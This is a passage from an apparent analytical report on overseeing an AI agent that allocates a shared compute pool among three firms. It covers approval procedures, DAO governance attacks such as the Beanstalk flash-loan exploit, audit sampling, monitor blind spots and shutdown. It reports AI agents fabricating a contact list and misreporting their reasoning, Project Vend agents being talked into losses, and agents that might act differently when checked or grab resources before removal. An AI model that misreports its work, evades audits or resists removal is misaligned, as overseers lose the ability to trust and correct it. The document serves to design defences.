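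Proposers can sometimes skip the early steps in such a procedure. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the poll is only a custom, and a proposer can go straight to the binding vote. The pool's meter should therefore reject any new rule that lacks a record of every required step.

The firms also need to be sure that the meter will run the rule they approve. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe how an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures cryptocurrency payments, in May 2023. The attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted. After the members approved it, the attacker replaced the program attached to the proposal with a malicious one. To prevent this, the data centre could take a digital fingerprint of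 the code when the agent files its proposal and install only code with the same fingerprint.

Giving notice of a policy change doesn't help if nobody reads it. Before robbing a dormant DAO called Synthetify in 2023, an attacker filed more than 20 decoy proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them, and the malicious proposal then passed unopposed. A governing agent that files 20 honest proposals a week could unintentionally cause the same inattention, so the firms should limit it to one or two open proposals at a time. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for another blockchain, warns that a proposer can also choose a holiday or a busy period when few people vote. It lists two possible remedies, notice periods and delays that lengthen when participation is low, but leaves open whether they work. A simple start for the three firms would be to count only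 working days toward the notice period.

If C does not reply, a rule that needs C's consent fails, while a rule that C can only veto passes. Silence is poor evidence of agreement, since Feichtinger and colleagues found that on average only about 5% of all tokens were used to vote in the DAOs they examined. The agent should therefore need C's written consent to cut C's quota, but a veto period is enough for the firms that lose nothing.

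Requiring unanimous consent can't work where thousands of people are affected, because any one of them could block a change. *Resourced Authority* proposes that supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and that a formula give more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. For each side, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 each count as (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts as 36. The scheme depends on knowing which contributors are separate people. If the objector could pose as nine people giving 4 each, the same 36 would count as 324.

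In *Resourced Authority*, permission also expires. An agent runs on a compute licence that lapses unless the participants renew it. Starting an agent takes a larger margin of support than keeping it running, so small shifts in opinion don't switch it on and off. For the pool, though, an easier test for renewal would favour whatever rule is already in force. If C had to consent to the original cut, it should have to consent to the renewal too.

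### Promises the governor can break

If the governing agent can skip the procedure, the firms have little reason to rely on its promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows why this matters even when the policymaker means well. In one of its examples, a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But people expect the government to find it better to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

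Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice today but will no longer be the best when it is time to carry it out, even though nobody's aims have changed. People who foresee the switch act on that expectation from the start, so the plan fails.

The same could happen in the pool. Suppose firm A could spend $6,000 to rewrite its software so that its daily work needs 733 fewer units. To encourage this, the governing agent promises that A may keep those units for new work for 60 days. If the new work earns $200 a day, A would earn $12,000, a net gain of $6,000. But once A has paid for the rewrite, the agent can raise total output by moving the spare units to B's queue immediately. A expects this, so it doesn't do the rewrite. B loses as well, because it would have had a claim on the spare units after 60 days.

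The agent in this example has no selfish motive, so making it kinder or more capable would not help. The proposed rule on unused quotas would create the same problem for every firm, since a firm that learned to do its work with fewer units would lose part of its quota.

A promise to A is worth more if the agent can't revoke it alone. The promise can still let A's quota vary with circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different events, as long as it does so in advance. The promise could state that A's quota will shrink in proportion to the whole pool, but not because A has become more efficient.

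A ruler can gain from losing the power to break promises. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that lenders trusted the English Crown more after the revolution of 1688 because others could now stop it from breaking its promises. The earlier Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and had often failed to repay on the agreed terms. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to raise taxes and change the law, and lenders' interests were well represented there. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. War with France also increased the need to borrow, and later historians have disputed how much of the change in borrowing came from the new constitution.

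Parliament's veto protected lenders because many of its members shared their interest in repayment. A veto held by firm B would not protect A in the same way, because B gains if the agent breaks the promise. A has to hold the veto itself, and the data centre has to enforce it. The agent must then keep the promise even if it turns out to be bad for the group, which is a good reason for the promise to expire after 60 days.

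### One planner and 100 workers

A policymaker can also do harm by changing a policy before anyone knows whether it works. *LLM Economist* tests this with one planner that sets income-tax rates for 100 simulated workers. All of them run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Each worker has a skill level and a short biography, such as a teacher's or an entrepreneur's, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner tries to raise a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low earners. It can change the rates only at the start of a tax year, and by at most 20 points in any income bracket.

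The researchers varied the length of the tax year. The number of tax years below is the total number of steps divided by the number of steps in a tax year.

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps in the run | Approximate number of tax years | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
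| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The researchers conclude that short years give workers too little time to adapt. But the run with 8-step years was only about a twentieth as long as the run with 128-step years, so some of the gap may reflect how much total time the workers had to learn. The planner had a fairly similar number of chances to change the rates in those two runs, 39 and 47. Only the runs in the last two rows have the same total length, and they suggest the planner lost nothing by making half as many changes.

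The "optimum" may also fall short of the best possible schedule, because the researchers found it by trying variations on the planner's own final schedule. The table gives one result per setting, with no range across repeated runs.

Another measurement supports the conclusion more directly. After a change in the tax rates, the workers' utility kept changing for about 120 steps before it settled, so a planner that acts every eight steps judges each tax by behaviour that is still changing. The firms could measure this settling time in their trial. If their agents take ten days to settle after a change in quotas, the firms would learn very little about the rule from a review after five days.

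In another version, the workers read the candidates' platforms at the end of each tax year and voted on whether to keep or replace the planner. With three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. Welfare jumped when a planner found a very good policy and drifted when a poor one was in place.

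The researchers say that voting stabilises long-run outcomes and adds to the gains in welfare. But near-annual turnover is hard to reconcile with stability, and they give no average welfare figure for the 100-worker election to compare with the figure for the unelected planner. The smaller election suggests that if the three firms had the power to replace the governing agent, A and B could use it against C. A replacement agent should inherit the existing policies and go through all eight steps to change them.

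### Limits on each change and on the total

*LLM Economist* caps any single change at 20 points and separately sets a lowest and a highest permitted rate. The pool needs both kinds of limit. If the only restriction were that the agent may not cut a quota by more than 20% at a time, five cuts could reduce a quota of 3,667 units to 2,933, then 2,347, 1,877, 1,502 and finally 1,202 units. The quota would then be 33% of its original size, even though every cut was within the limit.

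C's constitutional floor would stop the second of those cuts at 2,500 units, but many policies have no such limit. For example, the grant lets the agent change the fee for exceeding a quota by up to 10% once a week, so twelve increases in a row would more than triple the fee before the 90-day grant expired.

A cumulative limit caps how far a figure can move in total from a fixed starting point. The firms might allow a quota to move by at most 20% in one change and never more than 30% from the figure they last signed. C's quota could then fall no lower than 2,567 units. The starting point must change only when the firms sign a new figure. If the agent could cut 30% every 90 days and measure each cut from the latest quota, C would have 24% of its original quota after four cuts.

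The limits should not prevent a correction. Cutting a quota of 3,667 units by 20% leaves 2,933, and restoring the original quota then takes a 25% increase, which a 20% limit would block. The meter should always allow a return to the last quota that C approved.

Limiting the size of a change also limits the loss from a mistake. Suppose the agent cuts C's quota by 733 units a day because of a faulty usage record. C finds the error after five days, and the firms need two more days to reverse the cut, so C loses 733 × 7, or about 5,130 units. That is nearly a day and a half of its original quota. A 10% limit would have halved the loss. If C could have restored its own quota on the day it found the error, it would have lost only about 3,670 units.

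The firms can also use these figures to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a bad change loses 733 units a day for seven days, a good change gains the same amount each day, and a three-day delay exposes every bad change. Stopping a bad change avoids seven days of losses, while delaying a good one forgoes three days of gains. The delay is then worthwhile only if more than 30% of changes are bad. If it exposes only half of the bad changes, the threshold rises to about 46%. A competent agent should make bad changes less often than that, so routine delays may lose more than they save when changes are small and reversible. Delays make more sense for large changes, or where a late job could lose C a customer.

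### Why simulations and trials mislead

The simulation of the new quota rule might look excellent even though it uses records from a month in which unused units carried no penalty. If C needed more than 2,933 units on only two days last month, the records suggest that B could have the 733 units with almost no loss to C.

The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic forecasting in 1976. People's past behaviour depends partly on the policy they lived under, so a forecast based on that behaviour can fail once the policy changes. For example, firm A might be using 2,800 units a day under the new rule, just below the 80% threshold of 2,933. It could protect its quota by running pointless jobs that use another 134 units.

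A simulation can account for how agents respond to a new policy if the simulated agents are free to change their behavior, as the taxpayers in the AI Economist were. *LLM Economist* suggests that regular votes reduce the problem these responses create, because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting may help people drop a failed rule, but it does not help them predict how agents will respond to the next one.

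A live trial shows how agents actually respond to a new rule, but those responses may not last. An agent that knows the trial ends in 14 days has little reason to reorganise its work. A firm that wants the rule could also tell its agents to behave well until the trial is over. The trial also applies the new rule to only six of the 33 agents that share the pool, while the rest follow the old one. If the new rule makes the six ask for more units at midday, the pool may absorb the extra demand, but it may run out when all 33 do the same.

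Group size can change the result in less obvious ways. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and never sees the whole group, yet the group usually settles on one word.

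For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A trial with three agents would have suggested that the outcome was almost random. In another case, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

To study large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. However, the game is much simpler than sharing compute, and every group ran on copies of one model. The study is good evidence that a small trial can be misleading, but the firms can't use it to estimate how often their own trials will be.

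The firms could expand a trial in stages, from six agents to 15 and then to all 33, and check the results at each stage. The last stage puts the policy into full effect, so the first month after adoption is still part of the test. The firms should keep the old rule ready to restore and compensate any firm whose jobs suffer during the trial.

### Delays and vetoes on the blockchain

Of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, 24 count binding votes on a blockchain. Nine of those carry out an approved proposal with no delay, and the others wait one to three days. The delay gives people who dislike a decision time to withdraw their money before it takes effect. It also leaves time to cancel a decision that has become unwise. Aave, a lending service, has cancelled nine proposals after they passed.

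Firm C may have no other compute to move its jobs to, which would make a warning less useful, so it needs the power to stop a change during the delay. Attacks on DAOs provide some evidence for such a power. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to push through a harmful proposal. Five of the attacks failed, and in each of them a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But one of the successful attacks was on a DAO whose vetoer did not act, so a veto also depends on its holder paying attention. Ten cases are too few to estimate how well vetoes work.

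Last-minute votes can pass a proposal even when its opponents are paying attention. In July 2024, a group made three attempts to pass a proposal at Compound, another lending service. The first two failed, and opponents probably expected the third to fail too. But 82% of the votes in favour came in the last 34 minutes of voting, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million. Compound had no vetoer at the time and appointed one afterwards. Some DAOs extend the vote if it reaches the required turnout late. Lido, which pools cryptocurrency deposits, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. The three firms could similarly fix the final text early and accept only objections after that.

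A veto also has a drawback. At a DAO called Venus, the vetoer cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury although most of the votes supported it. This protected the money, but the same power could block any decision the members made. In the pool, a firm that vetoes a change should have to give a reason and say which figure or effect it disputes.

### Beanstalk's emergency route

Some researchers knew the danger of voting with borrowed tokens well before the most famous attack. In February 2020, they privately warned Maker, which issues a digital currency, that an attacker might take over its governance. They later added that this would be easier with a "flash loan", which lets someone borrow a huge sum without collateral if they repay it within the same blockchain transaction. According to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), Maker announced a 24-hour delay two weeks after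 the first warning.

Beanstalk, which also issued a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that bypassed its ordinary one. According to the security firm Halborn, a two-thirds majority could use it to enact a proposal 24 hours after it was filed. An attacker filed proposals, including one presented as a donation to Ukraine, and waited the required 24 hours. On 17 April 2022, the attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the loan briefly gave the attacker about 80% of the voting power. Within a single transaction, the attacker approved the emergency proposal, emptied Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loan.

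Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in stolen user assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. The team shut off governance and paused the system only after the money was gone. Beanstalk later added a safeguard that required several people to sign.

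The 24-hour wait failed because it came before the vote. Anyone who checked during those hours would have seen a proposal with almost no support, since the attacker had not yet borrowed the votes. The same wait after the vote would have defeated this attack, because the attacker could not have repaid the loan from stolen money within one transaction. The pool's three-day delay must therefore begin only when every signature has been collected and the text is final.

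An outside audit had not prevented the loss either. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the exploited code differed from the code it had checked, and that the developers disputed this. Either way, the firms should retest the emergency route whenever its code changes, because they may not use it for months.

### Emergency powers over policy

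The pool will have real emergencies. If a fault at the data centre cuts the pool to 7,000 units overnight, an equal split gives each firm 2,333 units, a drop of 36%. The limit of 20% per change would forbid that cut, and a 24-day procedure would be too slow. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that slow action can itself put a DAO at risk.

The firms can prepare for a shortage by approving the response in advance. A rule that cuts all quotas proportionally when the pool shrinks can go through all eight steps in a quiet month. The rule can include an exception to the 20% limit. On the night of the fault, once the meter shows that the pool has shrunk, the agent applies the rule instead of inventing a policy under pressure. The firms already know how their quotas will be cut.

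In an emergency that no plan covers, the agent should have the power to halt pending changes and return to the last policy that passed the full procedure. Freezing the current policy would be riskier, since it may be the problem. If the agent has just cut C's quota by mistake, a freeze would keep the cut in place. Beanstalk's emergency route, by contrast, let the majority take any action, with less time for anyone to object.

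A person should have to approve anything new. The firms could let two named people, from different firms, approve a temporary measure by phone, provided it respects every floor and ends within 24 hours. Finding them might take an hour. At a steady rate the pool uses about 458 units an hour, so even if all of them went to the wrong jobs, the wait would do less harm than a single day of the mistaken cut to C's quota.

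An agent could also declare an emergency every day and run the pool for months on measures that each last only a day. The meter should therefore count emergency days and block a fourth in any 30-day period unless all three firms sign. It should also block any emergency measure that changes this count, the floors or the approval procedure.

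## Auditing the agent, hearing complaints and taking the power back

The approval procedure can stop a bad rule before it takes effect, but the governing agent can still misapply a good one. It might treat firm C's long jobs as idle time, or accept firm B's late requests and refuse everyone else's. The three firms need an independent auditor to check its decisions for such errors. They also need a place to bring complaints and a way to remove the agent without stopping the pool.

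### Records the agent cannot edit

A log that only the governing agent keeps can be wrong even when the agent has no reason to mislead anyone. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

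An auditor who relied on the shared folder could have made the same mistake. The data centre should therefore keep the pool's log and let the governing agent add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that later changes show. Each firm should also sign the entries about its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the firm to that account of an action, though it does not prove that the action took place. The log should also record how the governing agent interpreted what it read, because the agent may misunderstand a correct figure and set the wrong quota.

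The auditor also needs figures that never pass through the governing agent, such as meter readings and the firms' own records of when jobs finished, because the agent can misreport what is left in the pool. Borah's kings usually did so when they had the option.

These figures should show results for each firm and each kind of job, because an average can hide a bad result for one group. Suppose firms A, B and C each run 1,000 jobs a month, and 5% of all jobs finish late. That could mean 30 late jobs at A, 30 at B and 90 at C. If half of C's jobs take more than six hours, 15% of those could be late, compared with 3% of its shorter jobs. C's shorter jobs would then be late no more often than jobs at A and B, so the auditor should examine how the agent handles long jobs before looking for bias against C.

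### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute identify four governance practices that become harder when many agents interact. The table applies them to the pool.

| Practice | Why many agents make it harder | What the firms could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: finding out which agent caused a result and who answers for it | Each firm holds only part of the record | Give every running copy of an agent its own identity, and connect the firms' logs |
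| Authorisation: making sure each action has a principal's permission | An agent without permission can ask one that has it to act | Check permission at every important action as well as at the start of a task |
| Oversight: seeing what agents do in time to intervene | There is too much to read, and the reasoning is spread across many agents | Limit how many cases each reviewer handles, and slow the agents when the queue grows too long |
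| Evaluation: finding out whether the whole system is fit for use | Agents that pass tests alone can fail together, and no firm can inspect another's agents | Test all the firms' agents together in a copy of the pool |

Each firm can log and limit its own agents, but firms need an agreement with each other to connect their logs or run a joint test.

Some failures can't be neatly attributed to one agent. Suppose the governing agent lowers the fee for midday use and all 33 agents move a job to noon. Each agent made a sensible choice, but the pool can't run all the jobs at once. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The firms should change the fee instead of looking for an agent to blame.

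Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options to weigh against cost and risk, and do not measure how much each one helps. They also acknowledge that testing agents together still lacks good methods. Agents adapt to one another, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and repeating a test enough times to see a pattern may be expensive.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Suppose the governing agent records that it lent out two of C's places because C's queue was short. That may be true, but a language model's account of its reasoning can leave out whatever changed the decision. Reid and colleagues say it is well established that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. They still consider that reasoning one of the best tools available, because the model uses it as a scratchpad and can't solve some tasks without writing down certain steps.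 An auditor should treat a stated reason as a lead to investigate.

An auditor can change the fact the agent gave as its reason and run the decision again. For example, the auditor could repeat Tuesday's decision 20 times with C's queue full. If the agent still lends out C's places in 18 of those runs, the short queue had little effect on its choice. If it stops lending them, the queue mattered, although something else may have mattered too. The auditor can then change other details one at a time, such as the order of the requests or the word "urgent".

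These tests require the exact inputs and the same version of the model, so the contract should oblige the supplier to keep old versions available until the deadline for complaints has passed.

Monitoring can also make the written reasoning less reliable. If the supplier rewards the agent during training for reasoning that reviewers like, the agent may learn to produce pleasing explanations without changing its decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitors' scores out of the training signal. They also warn that further training could move models away from reasoning in language people can read. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well on agents whose decisions people can't interpret. Tests of what the agent does will give the auditor more reliable evidence than its written reasoning.

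### How many decisions to check

The governing agent makes 1,440 decisions a day, so an auditor has to work from a sample. If a share p of decisions breaches the rules and the auditor checks n decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of decisions in breach | 50 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
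| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

If 2% of decisions are in breach, the auditor needs to check 149 decisions for a 95% chance of finding a breach. A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 3% of decisions were in breach, or about 43 a day, a sample of 100 would contain no breaches about 5% of the time.

Random samples often miss rare breaches, which may be the most harmful. The auditor should check every decision that moves more than, say, 500 units, and sample the rest. The sample should cover every firm and every part of the grant, including the last day. The auditor should draw the sample after the agent has made its decisions, so the agent cannot behave differently when it expects a check.

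The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. An auditor who misses one in five has only an 80% chance of finding a breach in 100 checks at the 2% rate. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring the miss rate by planting known errors among the cases reviewers see. For real past cases, they suggest having reviewers establish the right answers without time pressure, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted breaches, they miss about a quarter of similar breaches, though errors nobody thought to plant may be harder to catch.

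### Two monitors with one blind spot

The firms might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. With 29 breaches a day, two monitors that each miss 20% would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or about one a day, if their mistakes are independent. If they miss exactly the same breaches, they would still miss 20%, or about six a day.

Planted breaches can show how often two monitors miss the same ones. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 100 planted breaches. If both miss about four of the same breaches, their mistakes look independent. If both miss 15 of the same breaches, adding the second monitor reduces the number missed only from 20 to 15.

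Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervisor that shared many of the weaknesses of the agent it supervised. An AI agent called Claudius ran small shops for staff in Anthropic's offices. During the first phase, customers talked it into selling items at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

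After Seymour Cash became the supervisor, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. An auditor who counted only discounts would have judged the supervisor a success. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale.

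The supervisor and the shopkeeper were also both ready to accept an engineer's proposal for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither noticed the legal problem before another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence".

Procedures helped more than the chief executive did. Claudius became more realistic about prices and delivery times once it had to check them with research tools before making an offer. A separate agent that made clothing and other branded goods was also more successful than the chief executive. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work.

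The shops began to make money, but the models, tools and instructions changed during the same period, so the chief executive's contribution is unclear. Anthropic suggests that the shops may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. The experiment didn't test a supervisor running on a different model, so it can't show how much of the leniency came from using the same model.

The second monitor for the pool should read the meter directly, because using a different model would not be enough by itself. The agents in AI Village came from several companies, and the false list still spread because they relied on the same file. The second monitor should also reach its verdict before it sees the first monitor's, since language models tend to move towards an apparent consensus.

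### A hidden leader and a visible one

A team's results may also look normal while its agents behave unusually. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested this in a preregistered experiment of 365 runs, each with five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader. In others, a hidden orchestrator edited the team's messages, and the workers saw only a notice that team policy had changed. The remaining teams had no leader. About half of each kind also received long ethical instructions.

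In 180 of the runs, a simulated housing facility made increasingly coercive demands, and finally told the team to choose a member to send into the freezing cold. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to particular members or write a private monologue. Fukui's main measure, the "dissociation index", adds the share of private monologue to the amount of protective language and subtracts the amount of sexual language, after converting all three to a common scale.

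Among teams given the ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 under a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 under a visible leader, a gap of about one standard deviation. Flat teams averaged −0.08, which was not significantly different from the average under a visible leader. The individual roles differed more.

| Role, in teams with ethical instructions | Private monologue, as a share of actions | Public words per run |
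|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Worker under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Worker under a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Member of a flat team | 6.1% | 1,336 |

Fukui concludes that hidden power makes its holder withdraw and also affects workers who don't know about it. Much of the orchestrator's behaviour may have a simpler explanation. It was told that the other members could not directly see its statements, so it had less reason to speak publicly. Based on the averages in the table, the orchestrator's monologue accounts for about half of the gap in private writing between teams with hidden and visible leaders. The workers account for the other half, which this doesn't explain because they received no such instruction.

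In the other 185 runs, the teams reviewed a software specification. In 125 of them, the specification contained a contradiction, a security flaw and a privacy problem. All of those teams found at least one error, and they found each error at least 98% of the time. Fukui argues that safety tests based only on output would miss the changes in private behaviour. But nearly every team got the maximum score, so the test could not show whether a hidden leader makes the work worse. The dissociation scores also came from a different task, so the two results are hard to compare.

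The keyword scoring was also generous. All 60 teams that reviewed a clean specification triggered it too, though with about half as many matches.

The psychological terms are open to dispute. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked the keyword counts against human judgement. The index also counts protective language as a sign of dissociation, while the paper elsewhere treats a lack of it as harmful. The registration came after the first task's data were collected but before any analysis, and it omitted the comparison between orchestrators and their workers. All the main results come from one model. In small pilots with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that found at least one error fell from 89% to 62% and then 11% over three rounds, so a cheaper model may not produce equally reliable output.

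The experiment shows that workers can fail to notice a hidden governor. A keyword search of their messages for signs of suspicion produced 16 matches, all false alarms. An agent that doesn't know who changed a rule can't tell its firm whose decision to challenge, so every rule in the pool should include the name of the agent that made it.

### Who can complain, and to whom

Any one of the three firms should be able to appeal against a decision that affects it. Its agents could file the appeal automatically, provided a named person at the firm confirms it within a day. Customers would still complain to the firm they pay.

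A program could first recalculate the decision from the meter readings and the grant, which would settle complaints about simple mistakes within minutes. Disputes about judgement should go to a person whom all three firms chose and pay in equal shares. The governing agent should supply its records but take no part in deciding the dispute. If either side appeals again, someone else should hear the case.

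An appeal about Wednesday's quota does little good if the reviewer doesn't decide it until Friday. The firms therefore need interim relief, a temporary order that protects the complaining firm until then. If C objects before a change takes effect, its old quota could stay in force for up to 24 hours. Once B has started a job with the extra units, the reviewer also has to consider B's losses.

Suppose C would lose $3,000 by waiting, returning the units would cost B $1,000, and the reviewer thinks C has a 40% chance of being right. Refusing relief has an expected cost of 0.4 × $3,000, or $1,200. Granting it has an expected cost of 0.6 × $1,000, or $600. The reviewer should grant relief even though C will probably lose its appeal. Both firms have a reason to exaggerate their losses, so each should have to show a contract or similar document. If C loses the appeal, it can repay the units from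 later quotas, as long as it keeps its guaranteed minimum.

When a complaint succeeds, the reviewer should also look for similar decisions against firms that did not complain.

### Law in Silico's simulated court

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated what a legal system does for the weaker side in a dispute. The simulation placed a company and three workers, all language-model agents, in an isolated town for four simulated months. The company tried to maximise its profit, while the workers tried to maximise a welfare score based on their cash, hours, wages and workplace safety. The workers could negotiate, protest, strike or sue. Language models also served as the court, legislature and enforcement body, and the legislature could write new laws when lawsuits exposed a gap.

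The researchers ran each version six times.

| Legal system | Workers' average welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8 |
| No laws at first, but a legislature that can add them | 67.5 |
| Basic labour laws from the start | 74.7 |
| Basic labour laws, but suing costs $200 and counts as absence from work | 69.6 |

The workers did worse when they had to spend money and time to sue. An appeal to the pool's reviewer should therefore be free, and a firm should not lose compute for filing one. To limit the reviewer's caseload, the firms could allow one open appeal per decision.

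In a version with a corrupt legal system, each ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being changed to favour the company. The workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run on average, compared with 7 under an honest system, while the company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3. A drop in complaints may therefore mean people have given up. The firms' auditor should track who complains and who wins as well as the total number of complaints, and should ask firms that never complain whether they think complaining is worth the trouble.

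In the runs without laws, the company also offered individual workers better terms to break up their protests. It tried this eight times, and in seven cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. A complaints route that required two firms to act together would be vulnerable to the same tactic, since B could offer A a favour not to join C's complaint.

These results are suggestive at best. The scores varied a lot compared with the gaps between them, so with six runs each, some of the differences could be due to chance. The same model, DeepSeek-Chat, played the judge and both sides, and the harm from corruption was largely built into the rules. Wang and colleagues describe no second court or interim relief, so the simulation provides no evidence on either.

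### Suspending and replacing the agent

The firms should agree on grounds for suspension before they appoint the agent. It is hard to agree on them fairly during a dispute, when each firm knows whether it gains from the agent's decisions.

| Trigger | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to change a floor, its own limits or the log | The data centre's program | Immediate suspension |
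| The meter and the agent's records differ by more than 1% for two days | The data centre's program | Suspension until the auditor explains the gap |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Any one firm | Suspension until the new version passes the original tests |
| The reviewer upholds three complaints from the same firm in 30 days | The auditor | A special audit and a vote on removal |

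Automatic triggers need testing too. A trigger with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm has about a 60% chance of suspending a sound agent at least once during a 90-day grant, which is tolerable only if a suspension does little harm.

Letting any one firm suspend the agent for a few days also protects C if A and B are happy with an agent that mistreats C. Removing the agent permanently could require the agreement of two firms, and appointing its successor should require all three, so that power is easier to take away than to grant. A firm that does better without the agent might suspend it repeatedly, so each firm could have two suspensions per grant of authority, after which it would have to convince the reviewer before suspending the agent again.

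The data centre must also verify that an order is genuine. In Anthropic's shop experiment, a staff member convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on what to name the chief executive. Claudius then seemed to confuse naming the chief executive with appointing one, and announced that a human employee had won the job. The people running the project had to put Seymour Cash back in charge. In the pool, the firms should send signed orders straight to the data centre, which can act on them without relying on the governing agent.

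The data centre should cancel the agent's credentials before anyone tells the agent about its removal, so that it can't grab units at the last minute. Asking the agent to return its credentials is not enough, because software can keep copies. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new one. The pool's meter should therefore check every request against the current list of credentials.

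The governing agent's sub-agents may also keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal down to them, giving each one a fixed lifespan and capping how many can run at once. To confirm that the removal worked, the data centre can try to draw one unit with each of the old credentials.

Meanwhile, the pool runs on a caretaker rule. The meter applies the plain rotation, with seven or eight of each firm's agents at work each day. Existing loans end at midnight. Nobody can arrange new loans, change fees or impose penalties, although two named people from different firms can still handle emergencies. Promises the firms have already approved stay in force. The caretaker rule should have no expiry date, because if it expired before the firms chose a successor, the pool would have no rule.

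The supplier should hand over the current policies, open requests and unresolved complaints in machine-readable form, then delete the firms' confidential data. The old agent should not choose or train its successor. Candidates should be tested on the cases that the old agent got wrong. They should preferably run on a different model, since the same model may repeat the same mistakes. For two weeks, the new agent could calculate quotas that are not applied at the meter, so that the firms can compare them with the rotation. It could then start with a small reserve before taking on the whole job.

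### When the firms cannot afford to remove it

The power to remove an agent is useless if nobody can bear the consequences of using it. If a city let an agent assign its ambulances and then dismissed its dispatchers, it could not safely suspend the agent, even if it had the contractual right to do so.

The three firms could reach a similar position gradually. B might accept more urgent orders because it expects to borrow compute. Staff who no longer set quotas may forget how. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee automated systems can lose the skills needed to judge those systems. The firms' software may also come to depend on the supplier's formats and identity system.

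Suppose a faulty agent costs the firms $2,000 a day, and replacing it would cost $60,000 in late jobs and extra staff. Removing it saves money only if it would otherwise stay for more than 30 days. If the firms are only 50% sure that the agent is at fault, the threshold rises to 60 days. With less than 60 days left on the grant, they may wait for the grant to expire. But replacing the agent then would still cost $60,000, which gives them a reason to renew. The supplier could also raise its price, knowing that the firms would pay a lot to avoid replacing the agent.

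If most of the $60,000 cost of removing the agent would come from B's late jobs, B will probably vote to keep it even when A and C would be better off without it. The firms could agree in advance to share the cost of a removal, so that B's vote depends less on its own losses.

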